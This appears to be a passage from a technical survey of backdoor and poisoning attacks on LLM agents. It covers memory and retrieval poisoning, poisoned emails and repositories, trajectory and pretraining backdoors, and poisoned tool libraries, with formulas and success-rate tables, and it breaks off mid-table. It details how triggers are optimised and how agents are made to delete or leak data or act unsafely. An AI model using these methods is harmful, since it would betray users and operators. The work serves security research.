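$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{LLM}(q\oplus t,\,\mathcal{E}_K(q\oplus t,\mathcal{D}_p))=a_m\}\big]$$

$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\mathbb{1}\{\mathrm{LLM}(q,\,\mathcal{E}_K(q,\mathcal{D}_p))=a_b\}\big]$$

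The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The upper line is the share of triggered requests on which the agent takes the attacker's action $a_m$, and the lower line is the share of ordinary requests on which it takes the normal action $a_b$. These two shares correspond to the two halves of the backdoor definition, although the attack doesn't change the model's weights.

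Words can't be adjusted by small amounts as weights can, so maximising these averages directly is difficult. Chen and colleagues solve a substitute problem:

$$\min_t\; L_{\text{uni}}(t)+\lambda L_{\text{cpt}}(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{tar}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{tar}},\;\; L_{\text{coh}}(t)\le\eta_{\text{coh}}$$

$L_{\text{uni}}$ falls as the trigger moves requests away from ordinary ones in embedding space, and $L_{\text{cpt}}$ falls as triggered requests move closer to one another. $\lambda$ sets the balance between these two terms. $L_{\text{tar}}$ falls as the attacker's action becomes more likely, and $L_{\text{coh}}$ falls as the request reads more naturally. The two $\eta$ values are limits the attacker sets.

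The embeddings of ordinary requests are widely spread, but the trigger moves the embedding of any request into the same region, which contains no ordinary requests. The planted entries also contain the trigger, so their embeddings are in that region and become the nearest neighbours of triggered requests. This explains why a few entries are enough and why requests without the trigger rarely retrieve them. When Chen and colleagues left out $L_{\text{uni}}$, the retrieval rate for one question-answering agent fell from 65.5% to 25.5%.

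The experiments tested three agents, each with two language models (GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3) and two kinds of retriever. The table gives the average over these four combinations.

| Agent | Entries in memory | Planted entries | Attacker's goal | Retrieval | Action after retrieval | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | About 23,000 past driving decisions | 20 | A sudden stop | 81.2% | 80.3% | 57.5% |
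| Question answering | About 10,000 Wikipedia passages | 4 | A wrong or unhelpful answer | 63.8% | 43.1% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 700 past tasks | 2 | Deleting patient data | 98.4% | 54.7% | 61.6% |

The retrieval rate counts only cases in which every selected entry was planted. The action rate is the share of those cases in which the agent chose the attacker's action. The end-to-end rate measures how often the final effect occurs, such as a car straying too far from its correct path over the next three seconds.

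Each entry planted for the driving agent recorded a situation in which stopping was correct, with the trigger added, so a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the action, much as in a clean-label attack on training data. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of 0.74 percentage points across the three agents.

The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval rate was that high. The average was 59.4% for the action and 62.6% end to end. The abstract also reports a poisoning rate below 0.1%, which is true of the driving and question-answering agents but not of the health-records agent, where two of 700 records, or about 0.3%, were poisoned.

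The end-to-end rate is higher than the 48% ($0.812\times0.594$) we would expect if every success depended on both earlier stages. One reason is that an attack can succeed when only some of the selected entries are planted, and the strict retrieval rate excludes these cases. But some of the counted successes are probably errors the agent would have made without an attack. In one comparison on question answering, Llama 3 with BadChain's trigger had an end-to-end rate of 45.1%, even though the retrieved entries were all planted in just 1.2% of cases and the agent never took the attacker's action. Llama 3 got about half the questions wrong without any attack. Chen and colleagues give no end-to-end rate for unattacked agents, so the effect of the attack is uncertain.

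The researchers designed the trigger with full access to the encoder. It often worked on other encoders too, including a closed one from OpenAI, so an attacker could develop a trigger on a public encoder and use it against a closed one. When requests were reworded as a defence, the attack's end-to-end success rate was still 50% for the driving agent and 62% for the question-answering agent, but it fell to 17% for the health-records agent.

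### How an entry reaches later tasks

PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison assume that the attacker can write to the store. An agent that records its own experience can do the writing for them. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process with two operations. Before session $t$, the agent reads from its memory the context $c_t$ that fits the user's prompt $x_t$. After the session, it updates the memory with $\tau_t$, the full trajectory:

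$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, $\rho$ is the search and $U$ is the step that stores new material, for example by summarising it or merging it with older entries. The trajectory includes every tool result. If an attacker controls one result in session 3, $U$ can write its content into $M_3$, and $\rho$ can return it in any later session, even if the attacker has no access to that session.

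Suppose a coding agent reads in a document that small changes don't need testing, and stores the claim. A week later, another user asks for a small change. The agent finds the entry, skips the tests and finishes without an error. If it stores successful tasks as examples, its own work now becomes a second entry in favor of skipping tests. Deleting the original entry would leave the second in place, so an operator would also have to trace which later entries depended on the original.

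In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) attacked this kind of learning in a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o, from MetaGPT, an open framework for software agents. The attacker supplies a document, such as a project's README file, that leads the agent to store false records of past successes. These records present unsafe habits, such as skipping validation, as good practice. The agent treats them as its own experience and has no record of where they came from.

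This agent searches its memory twice, once by shared words and once by embeddings, and uses the results of both searches, so a planted record needs to rank highly in only one. Srivastava and He report that a small number of planted records made up a large share of what the agent retrieved on ordinary tasks. This shows that planted records can be retrieved, but the attack works only if they also change what the agent does.

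The memory attack is called trigger-free, but the kind of task acts as the trigger, as in the data-poisoning attack by Sun and colleagues. The memory attack's threat model also assumes that the agent runs code it finds in documents. An attacker who can get code run this way could do a lot of harm immediately, so the memory mainly adds persistence. The effect lasts until somebody clears the planted records, and it can reach other users who share the memory.

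### Poisoning a memory by email

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) assumed an attacker with much less access, who can only send emails or calendar invitations to somebody whose assistant reads them and stores what it learns. A message might claim that a colleague has a new email address. When the user later asks the assistant to email that colleague, the assistant retrieves the false address and sends the message to the attacker.

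The researchers tested five memory systems with four language models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After each assistant had processed a simulated working week of emails and meetings, they ran 16 attack scenarios five times each. On average, the assistants stored the harmful content in about 98% of cases, and it changed their behaviour in about 60%. The paper describes the 60% as a rate after retrieval, in which case the rate for the whole attack is somewhat lower. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek, the assistants retrieved the planted entry about 94% of the time, so most of the attacks that failed did so after the model had read the entry.

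Activation rates depended on the form of the memory. ExpeL, which stores past sequences of actions instead of facts, had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63%. Torres and colleagues suggest that its model treats old sequences as examples rather than authoritative facts. But ExpeL was the most vulnerable to an ordinary prompt injection, which succeeded 92% of the time against it and almost never against most of the others.

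A false address looks like information, so filters that search for instructions can miss it. One detector, based on GPT-5.4-mini, recognised 85% of the attack messages when they gave orders but only 6% when they stated false facts or made polite requests. Torres and colleagues built a defence that checks each message before the assistant stores it and each memory before the assistant uses it. The strictest version reduced the attacks' average success rate to below 12% with three of the models and to 20% with Llama 3.1, with little loss of normal performance. They tested the defence only against attackers who didn't know about it.

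### Poisoned repositories

A coding agent reads a whole repository, the folder that holds a project's code, and often runs parts of it. *Trojan Horse* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls the repository. When a developer asks the agent for legitimate work, such as fixing a bug, harmful code hidden in the project runs along the way. For the attack to work, the agent only has to miss this code. It doesn't have to believe a false claim or follow a planted instruction, so the generation condition doesn't apply in its usual form.

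The researchers attacked four coding agents, including Claude Code, and counted an attack as successful only if the harmful code had a measurable effect. Attacks meant to install a lasting backdoor in the software succeeded in more than 90% of repositories with every agent. The rate was between 65% and 94% for tampering with security settings, and between 41% and 85% for stealing data or destroying files. Averaged over the four goals, the rate ranged from 65% for Claude Code to 75% for the least resistant agent.

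This attacker can test different versions of a poisoned repository on the target agent in advance, using the same task, and stop when one works. The method needed about five trials per repository for backdoors and eight for theft or destruction. The attack success rates therefore count a repository as a success if at least one version worked. Against one of the agents, a simple attack with one attempt and no prior testing succeeded in 2.9% of repositories for data theft and in none for file destruction.

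An attacker who doesn't know which agent the developer uses must rely on the attack working across agents. Data-theft attacks that had worked on Claude Code also worked on the other three agents in 78.6% of cases, but attacks made for those agents worked on Claude Code in only 32.3%. Yang and colleagues tested only repositories whose attacks had already worked on one agent, so the figures overstate the chance that a new attack would succeed.

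### What access each attack needs

These studies assume different kinds of access, so their success rates don't show which attack is the greatest danger in practice.

| Study | What the attacker can change | What else the attack needs | Could an outsider do this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | The document store | The target question | Yes, if the store copies public pages |
| Chen and colleagues | The agent's memory or knowledge base | An encoder to practise on, and the trigger in the user's request | Only with a way to write to the store and influence requests |
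| Srivastava and He | A document the agent reads | An agent that runs code from documents and keeps a lasting memory | Yes, if the agent accepts outside files |
| Torres and colleagues | A message in the user's inbox | An assistant that stores incoming messages | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | A code repository | A copy of the agent for rehearsal, and a developer who uses the repository | Yes, but a developer has to choose it |

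How easily an attacker can plant documents for PoisonedRAG depends on where the system gets its documents. Zou and colleagues cite a cautious estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A company's private store is harder to reach, although an employee could plant a text there.

Torres and colleagues criticise AgentPoison for assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's memory. They make a similar objection to MINJA, an earlier attack that plants records through ordinary requests to the agent, because a personal assistant accepts requests only from its owner. The objection to MINJA is weaker when an agent's users share one memory, since any of them could be the attacker.

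The email attack needs the least access of the five and still changed the assistants' behaviour in most of the tests. But the tests used a simulated office, and the assistants, which Torres and colleagues had adapted from research systems, had no rule about what to store. A commercial assistant that asks its owner before saving a new address would give the attacker less opportunity.

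## How can a backdoor change an agent's plan?

An agent reaches its result through a series of steps, so an attacker can interfere with those steps as well as the result. The trigger can also appear partway through a task, in something the agent reads. Most attacks in this section plant the backdoor in the agent's model, instructions or tools, whereas those in the previous section relied on documents and memories.

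### Trajectories and triggers

Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, classify attacks on agents that follow ReAct, a common design in which the model writes a short thought before each action. At step $i$, the agent writes a thought $t_i$, takes an action $a_i$ and receives an observation $o_i$ from its environment $O$, such as a website:

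$$(t_i,a_i)\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid q,\,t_{<i},\,a_{<i},\,o_{<i}),\qquad o_i=O(a_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's query, $\pi_\theta$ gives the model's probabilities for possible thoughts and actions, and the subscript $<i$ stands for all earlier steps. The last step, $N$, contains the final answer.

The attacker writes a set $D^*$ of poisoned trajectories and trains the model to make them as likely as possible:

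$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{D^*}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\pi_\theta(t_i^*,a_i^*\mid q^*,\,t_{<i}^*,\,a_{<i}^*,\,o_{<i}^*)\Big]$$

The product has one factor for each step, so the attacker can poison any step. The observations appear only as conditions because the environment produces them and the model doesn't learn to write them.

Yang and colleagues classify backdoor attacks on agents by where the trigger appears and whether the final result changes. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent for a kettle under £30. Normally the agent searches for kettles, compares them and buys the best one, from Brand B. The attacker wants the agent to favour Brand A.

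| Form | Trigger | What the agent does | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | Searches, compares and buys the best kettle | Brand B |
| Query attack | The request is for a kettle | Searches only for Brand A's kettles | Brand A |
| Observation attack | The search results include a Brand A kettle | Searches normally, then buys that kettle without comparing | Brand A |
| Thought attack | The request is for a kettle | Always uses Brand A's price-comparison tool, then chooses normally | Brand B |

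A query attack can change the agent's plan from the first step or from a later one. For example, an agent told to delete one file might find the right folder normally and then delete everything in it. An observation attack can change the plan only after the agent has received an observation.

In a thought attack, the user gets the right kettle, but a single call to the tool is enough to reveal to Brand A what the user was looking for. A defender who checked only the final purchase would find nothing wrong, so they would have to inspect the agent's steps.

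The two distinctions also allow a fourth combination, which Yang and colleagues did not test. The agent could open Brand A's page whenever the brand appears in the search results but still buy the best kettle.

All these triggers are ordinary requests or products, like the topic triggers described earlier.

### How many poisoned trajectories an attack needs

For the query and observation attacks, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion weights on AgentInstruct, a collection of 1,866 trajectories from six agent tasks. Of these, 351 came from WebShop, a simulated online shop. The attacker wanted users who asked for sneakers to get Adidas ones. GPT-4 wrote the poisoned trajectories, and the researchers tested each attack on 100 requests.

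| Poisoned trajectories | Share of all training data | Share of shopping data | Query attack ASR | Observation attack ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 73% | 49% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 7.9% | 83% | 50% |
| 40 | 2.1% | 10.2% | 100% | 78% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 12.5% | 100% | 78% |

The observation attack was harder to train, perhaps because the trigger was one product in a long page of results. Its figures include some purchases that would have happened anyway, since the unaltered agent showed the attacker's behaviour on 9% of requests. Training on five poisoned trajectories raised that rate by only eight percentage points.

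The backdoored agents still completed most sneaker requests, but they bought less suitable shoes. Training on 50 poisoned trajectories lowered the score for how well a purchase met the request from 65.4 to 48.3 in the query attack and from 64.5 to 40.0 in the observation attack. Some of this drop came from the extra training, since agents trained on 50 additional clean trajectories scored 61.8 and 54.8 on the same two tests.

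False activations were rare. Agents with the query backdoor bought Adidas products for 0.5% to 1% of 200 requests that didn't mention sneakers, and all of those requests were about shoes.

A broader trigger covering shirts, boots and other clothing lowered the attack success rate to 68% for the query attack and 61% for the observation attack. Yang and colleagues attribute this to clean trajectories in which users asked for similar goods and the agent bought other brands. The loss calculation for poisoned text predicts the same effect when clean examples contain the trigger.

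Diluting the poisoned data weakened the query attack less than the observation attack. Adding about 3,800 ordinary conversations reduced the 50 poisoned trajectories from 2.6% to 0.9% of the training data. The attack success rate was 99% for the query attack but fell from 78% to 64% for the observation attack. The query result fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

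The thought attack used ToolBench, a collection of tasks that require software tools. The attacker wanted the agent to use one particular translation tool out of three. The training set had about 4,000 examples, including 80 for translation. Yang and colleagues varied the share of those 80 that used the attacker's chosen tool from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the agent called that tool more often and completed about as many tasks as before.

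Every poisoned example in this experiment is a correct translation made with a legitimate tool, so to detect the attack, reviewers would have to notice that the other two tools are missing. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the attack, because the comparison agent had seen no examples that used the attacker's tool. An agent trained on an even mixture of examples from all three tools would presumably choose the attacker's tool about a third of the time.

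### Active and passive triggers

*BadAgent* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) divides triggers by how they reach the agent. An active trigger is text that the attacker types into the agent's input, which requires access to the running agent. A passive trigger is something the attacker leaves in the environment for the agent to find, such as a product listing or a button on a web page.

The researchers tested an active trigger on an agent that operates a computer, trying to make it download and run a harmful program. They tested passive triggers on a web-browsing agent, trying to make it click a hidden button, and on a shopping agent, trying to make it buy a certain product. The models had 6 to 13 billion weights, and they trained only small parts of them.

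The attack success rate (ASR) was between 85% and 100% for every combination of model, task and training method. None of the agents took the attacker's action in tests without the trigger. Further training on clean data left the ASR at 90% or more.

These rates come from small test sets, each a tenth of the task's data, or about 35 trajectories for shopping. The poisoning rate is also unclear. The paper gives it as 50%, but its main results for one model, ChatGLM3, are identical to those it lists elsewhere under 100%. When 20% of the data was poisoned, the ASR for the computer agent was 35% with one training method and 100% with the other, so the poisoning rate matters more for one method than the other.

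The threat model in *BadAgent* is mainly model poisoning, in which the attacker publishes a finished model and victims use it directly or train it further. Yang and colleagues poison only training trajectories in their experiments, so their results also apply to an attacker who publishes a dataset and never touches the victim's model.

### Sample plans in the system prompt

An attacker can also plant an agent backdoor without training anything. Agent Security Bench, a benchmark of attacks on agents, includes a Plan-of-Thought backdoor that works through the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Many operators put sample plans there to show the agent how to divide a task into steps. The attacker alters some of these samples the way BadChain alters worked examples, except that the extra step leads to a tool call instead of a calculation. In the kettle example, the altered samples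 might end with a visit to Brand A's shop, and the agent would then add that visit to its plan whenever a request contains the trigger.

The attacker must control the system prompt, and the agent must have access to a suitable tool. The benchmark counts an attack as successful if the agent uses the attacker's tool.

### Backdoors that reach robots

Some robots follow programs that a language model writes for each request. The model learns the format from a few examples in its prompt, each of which pairs an instruction with a short program. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned these examples. (An embodied agent is one that senses and acts in a physical or simulated world.)

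The attack uses two triggers. An everyday word in the user's request makes the model add a call to a function the attacker supplied. That function misbehaves only once the robot's camera sees a certain object, so a developer who tests the program without the object will see normal behaviour.

The attacker has to get the function into the robot's software, for example through an update. Someone with that much access could do harm without involving the language model. In this attack, the model determines when a program includes a call to the function.

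Liu and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 in three settings. The attack success rate was 82.5% for simulated household tasks, 83.3% for a simulated robot arm, and between 86.6% and 92.5% for four tasks with images. The model also added the attacker's function to between 6.7% and 10.9% of programs when the request didn't contain the trigger word, which is a high false-activation rate for a backdoor.

To write the poisoned examples, the researchers set up a contest between language models. One model writes programs from the examples, and a judge model evaluates them. Two other models, called modifiers, then revise the wording of the examples and the judge's instructions. With $P_G$ for the poisoned examples, $P_D$ for the judge's instructions, $F$ for the target model and $D$ for the judge, the objective is

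$$\min_{P_G}\max_{P_D}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(P_D,x,y)+\log\big(1-D(x,F(P_G,x))\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is an instruction and $y$ its original program. The judge gets better at telling the original programs from the model's, which forces the examples to improve. No model's weights change. The modifiers also reason step by step about which words to replace.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of this method to see which mattered, using a task in which the program answers questions about pairs of images.

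| How the examples were prepared | ASR | Attacker's function added without the trigger word |
|---|---|---|
| Judge contest and step-by-step reasoning | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Judge contest only | 78.4% | 10.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 24.8% | 11.4% |
| Random choice of examples | 20.6% | 12.0% |

The judge accounts for most of the improvement. Reasoning alone was only 4.2 points better than choosing examples at random, but it added 12.1 points when combined with the judge. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey of backdoors that involve reasoning, attributes the hidden backdoors to optimisation guided by chain-of-thought reasoning. The ablation suggests repeated feedback matters more, although it covers only one task.

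The researchers also tested the attack on real vehicles. A small robot car attempted three manoeuvres 20 times each with the trigger object in view, and the attack succeeded in 90% to 100% of runs. The car also failed in 20% to 25% of runs without the object, so the attack caused fewer failures than its success rate suggests. The results were clearer for a full-size vehicle on a closed road, which hit cardboard boxes in eight of ten runs with the object in view and in none of ten without it. In the other two runs with the object, the camera failed to recognise it.

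### Errors that spread between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents that rely on each other's reports. *FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) attacked two such driving systems through their function library, a shared list of tools with written descriptions. Agents choose tools by reading these descriptions, so the attacker adds a tool or changes a description to make an agent pick the wrong tool.

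In one of the systems, AgentDriver, a perception agent calls tools to find out what is on the road. It sends its report to a planning agent, which chooses the car's path, and to a memory agent, which adds past experience. A reasoning agent combines the report with the past experience and passes its conclusion to the planning agent.

Suppose a false tool result leads the perception agent to report a clear road when a van is parked ahead. The planning agent receives this report directly, then a conclusion from the reasoning agent that agrees with it. The agreement looks like confirmation even though both messages depend on the same false result. Adding agents therefore provides little protection unless at least one has its own source of information.

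The second system, AgentThink, alternates between agents that reason and agents that call tools, so a false result early in the chain can affect every later stage. Long and Li report attack success rates above 86% on both systems.

*FuncPoison* leaves the weights unchanged, so it is an inference-phase attack, close to prompt injection. It has no separate trigger phrase. The nearest thing to a trigger is an agent consulting the library, which happens during normal driving.

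### Comparing stages of an agent's work

These studies used different agents, models and tests, so their success rates are hard to compare. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, ran seven existing attacks in one framework and grouped them by the stage they interfere with. At each step $t$, the agent produces a plan $p_t$, retrieves material $m_t$ from memory and receives a tool result $o_t$. All three go into the context $x$ for the next step:

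$$x_{t+1}=x_t\cup\{p_t,m_t,o_t\}$$

An attack introduces false material at one stage of an agent's work. The agent's context keeps that material, so it can influence every later stage. For instance, a poisoned memory can change the next plan, which changes the next tool call. The framework records the agent's full trajectory, so researchers can see where the change began.

Feng and colleagues tested four applications. The attacker wanted the question-answering agent to give wrong answers, the coding agent to carry out destructive operations such as deleting a database, the web agent to buy the wrong item, and the driving agent to act unsafely, for example by stopping suddenly.

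The paper's abstract reports "trigger persistence" of 43.58% for planning attacks, 77.97% for memory attacks and 60.28% for tool attacks on GPT-based agents. The same three numbers appear in the results as average attack success rates, although the phrase suggests a measure of how long a trigger survived in the context. They can be reproduced from the individual success rates of two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, on three of the applications.

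| Stage | Average ASR of each attack | Average for the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain 43.6% | 43.58% |
| Memory | PoisonedRAG 81.4%, TrojanRAG 74.1%, AgentPoison 78.4% | 77.97% |
| Tools | AdvAgent 87.7%, DemonAgent 32.9% | 60.28% |

An attack success rate (ASR) of 77.97% means that the memory attacks achieved their goal in about 78% of triggered tests. The ASR doesn't show whether an attack succeeded because false material persisted through many steps or because it changed the very next action. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" in another sense, for an ASR measured again after a change to the model.

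The averages also hide large differences between attacks. The tool figure combines a very successful attack with a much weaker one. The planning figure comes from *BadChain* alone, because the other planning attack, *BadAgent*, requires access to the model's weights.

The averages also leave out the web agent. None of the six attacks on GPT-4o mini succeeded in more than 8.91% of the web tests. Including these results with equal weight would lower the averages to about 37% for planning, 68% for memory and 52% for tools.

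Feng and colleagues conclude that memory attacks are the most persistent, but this result depends on how much of the memory the attacker controls. The attack success rate is 77.97% when 20% of the memory is poisoned, but it falls to 53.06%, below the average for tool attacks, when 10% is poisoned. In the original AgentPoison experiments, less than 1% of the memory was poisoned.

The ranking holds for GPT-5.2, a newer model. Its results average about 36% for planning, 71% for memory and 58% for tools, although it was more accurate than the two smaller models on all three applications without an attack.

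Two of the attacks gave unexpected results. *BadAgent* had an attack success rate of only 7% to 27% in this benchmark, compared with at least 85% in the original paper. AdvAgent, designed for web agents, succeeded in at most 14% of the web tests but in most of the driving tests. Feng and colleagues describe the attacks as changes to single components of their framework and give no details of any fine-tuning, so their version of *BadAgent* may differ substantially from the original.

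BadChain succeeded on more than 90% of driving tests with all five open models, but on only 12% to 22% of their coding and question-answering tests. Feng and colleagues say this is because driving errors accumulate, since each action changes the situation the agent faces next. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two GPT models were slightly more vulnerable in coding (56% on average) than in driving (51%).

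The benchmark's clearest result is that an agent can carry out an attack while still doing its assigned task. On coding tasks, AgentPoison had an attack success rate of 98% against GPT-4o mini, whose accuracy fell only from 59.0% to 56.7%. An operator who checked only whether the code worked would have missed this attack, just as they would miss a thought attack.

### Changed plans and forced calls

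A plan is a choice of steps and their order. Many of the attacks in this section only add one step. If removing that step from the trajectory leaves what the agent would have done anyway, the attack has forced a tool call but hasn't changed the rest of the plan.

By this test, the Plan-of-Thought backdoor and the attack on robots are forced calls, since the altered examples add a step to an otherwise normal plan or program. *BadAgent*'s attack on the computer agent is also a forced call. In the training example that Wang and colleagues show, the agent runs the attacker's command and then returns to the user's task.

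Wang and colleagues also measured how often their agents took the correct steps, leaving out the attacker's step, which should show whether the rest of the plan stayed correct. On the computer tasks, one backdoored model scored 69.2% with the trigger and 68.3% without it, but another scored 36.6% with it and 61.2% without it. However, unaltered models scored 0% on the same tasks with the trigger, although it should not have disrupted their normal work. The measure may therefore include the attacker's step, so it is poor evidence about the rest of the plan.

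The query attack by Yang and colleagues comes closer to changing a plan. Once the agent adds a brand to its first search, every later step involves different products. Yang and colleagues suggest that one reason for the lower scores may be that some agents kept opening and closing product pages because no Adidas shoe fitted the request. In the observation attack, the agent searches normally and changes only its choice of product, while in the thought attack it changes which tool it uses.

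In FuncPoison, one wrong tool call produces a false report, which leads to a different route for the car. The later agents may all reason correctly from that report, so the attack changes the route without affecting how they plan.

None of these experiments tests whether a backdoor can change the order of an agent's steps. With a backdoor, a shopping agent might pay for a kettle before checking whether the seller accepts returns, when it would normally check first. Both trajectories contain the same tool calls, so action match would show no difference. A test would have to compare the order of the calls with and without the trigger, over enough runs to account for the agent's ordinary variation.

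## When in a model's production can an agent backdoor be planted?

In most of the trained attacks described so far, researchers planted the backdoor during fine-tuning and tested the model soon afterwards. A real agent goes through several stages before anyone uses it. Different people could interfere at each stage, and a backdoor planted early has to survive all the later ones.

| Stage | Who could interfere | What they need | What might remove the backdoor later |
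|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Anyone who publishes text online | Enough documents in the developer's data | All the training that follows |
| Fine-tuning | A supplier of training data, or whoever fine-tunes the model | Poisoned examples, or control of the training | Reinforcement learning, or the user's own fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning | Whoever runs a tool the model calls in training | Control of the tool's answers | Further training |
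| Storage | An intruder or an employee | Permission to change the weight files | Restoring the original files |
| Compression | Whoever publishes the uncompressed model | Control of the model before release | Running the model uncompressed |

### Pre-training

An attacker can poison pre-training text without access to the company that builds the agent. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted this way survives the training that turns a raw model into an agent. They used a command-line agent, which types commands into a terminal.

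The attacker wants the agent to download and run a script from the attacker's server whenever the trigger appears. The agent always runs the same command, but the attacker can rewrite the script long after training to change what happens on the victim's machine.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Roughly 500,000 short poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text. All later training used clean data. The models learned from about 144,000 example responses, then from 9,369 pairs of better and worse responses, and finally through reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

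Hu and colleagues compared two ways of writing the poisoned documents. Demonstrations are invented conversations in which an assistant sees the trigger and gives the attacker's command. Declarations are ordinary texts, such as technical notes, that present the link between trigger and command as fact. They also compared two triggers. One is a rare string, which has to reach the agent through something the attacker plants, such as a web page. The other is any file path that contains a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type in an ordinary request.

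The table gives the results for declarations after all the clean training. Each figure is an average over three models trained with different random seeds.

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 runs | File path, per run | Rare string, at least once in 32 runs | Rare string, per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
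| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate (ASR) of roughly 92% for the largest model. A prompt counted as a success if the agent gave the attacker's command in any of 32 runs. In a single run, the attack worked about half the time. Hu and colleagues prefer the higher figure because the attacker needs only one success.

The attack also worked unevenly across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per run with the rare string, about 44% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 runs. The measured figure was 10.5%, so most of the successes came from a small group of prompts. Differences between the three trained models can't explain the whole gap. The highest per-run rate among them was 4.0%, at which 73% of prompts would have at least one success in 32 runs, but no model exceeded 20.0%.

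Clean training did not remove the backdoor. With the file-path trigger, the largest model's 32-run rate rose from 30.2% after pre-training to 92.0% after the first clean step, fine-tuning on example responses. Hu and colleagues explain that the pre-trained model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives and answers requests. The two later steps barely changed the rate.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations, which reached only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string on the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest this may be because later training replaces the habit that demonstrations teach but never contradicts the belief that declarations teach, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, filters that look for suspicious conversations in web data would miss the more effective attack.

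The poisoned models performed about as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks and gave the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of runs without the trigger. The file path's advantage over the rare string may come partly from the test prompts, since an agent may be more willing to run a downloaded script when the user has asked for an installation. The prompts with file paths were requests to set up software. For the rare string, the researchers used other terminal tasks and rejected any request to download or install something.

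### Does a fixed number of documents suffice?

Souly and colleagues found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a gibberish backdoor regardless of the size of the model and its training set. Hu and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so they did not test whether the number of documents needed grows with the training set. However, they found that the same poisoned documents affected larger models more, which supports the view that a model's size does not protect it.

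The number of poisoned documents still mattered a great deal. In tests of the largest model with the rare string, the 32-run rate fell from 20.0% with about 500,000 poisoned documents to 0.8% with 50,000. It was 1.4% with 2,500, a small rise that Hu and colleagues attribute to chance, since they trained only one model at each poisoning level.

Those 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Yet the agent rarely responded to its trigger, while Souly and colleagues' models reliably produced gibberish. An exact command is harder to learn than gibberish, and the agent's backdoor also had to survive further training. The number of documents needed may be nearly constant for a given behaviour but much larger for some behaviours than for others.

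The file-path trigger might have worked with fewer poisoned documents, but Hu and colleagues did not test this. They expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, which is a long extrapolation from three small models, especially as results varied so much between random seeds. For the 1.7-billion-weight model with the file-path trigger, the 32-run rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across seeds.

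### Fine-tuning a coding agent

After pre-training, a model is trained on fewer examples, so each poisoned example makes up a larger share of the data, but the process is more private and the attacker needs a way into it. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes attackers who poison a public dataset, publish a model with the backdoor already in its weights, or tamper with the environment in which a developer records an agent's trajectories for training. In the last case, the attacker does not access the developer's own systems, because the developer collects the poisoned trajectories.

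Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account, that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can both make a coding agent run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on an experiment with poisoned checkpoints, a form of attack called model poisoning, which Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Kerkoporta*. The attacker fine-tunes an open model, publishes it as an improved coding model and then has no further control over it.

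A coding model works inside a harness, the software that shows it the available tools and carries out its tool calls. The backdoor's trigger is a phrase in a file or file name that the model comes across while working. The phrase makes the model issue a valid tool call that deletes the user's files, leaks the commands the user types or gives the attacker remote access to the machine.

Syros and colleagues attacked two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion weights, in two stages. They planted the backdoor with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example trajectories. They paired each poisoned trajectory with a version of the same task without the trigger, so that the model would learn to respond to the trigger rather than the task.

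Fine-tuning also made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have deterred users. Brief reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 normal tasks was meant to repair this. The table shows average scores on two coding benchmarks and the ASR for the attack that leaks the user's commands.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Before the attack | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
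| | After fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
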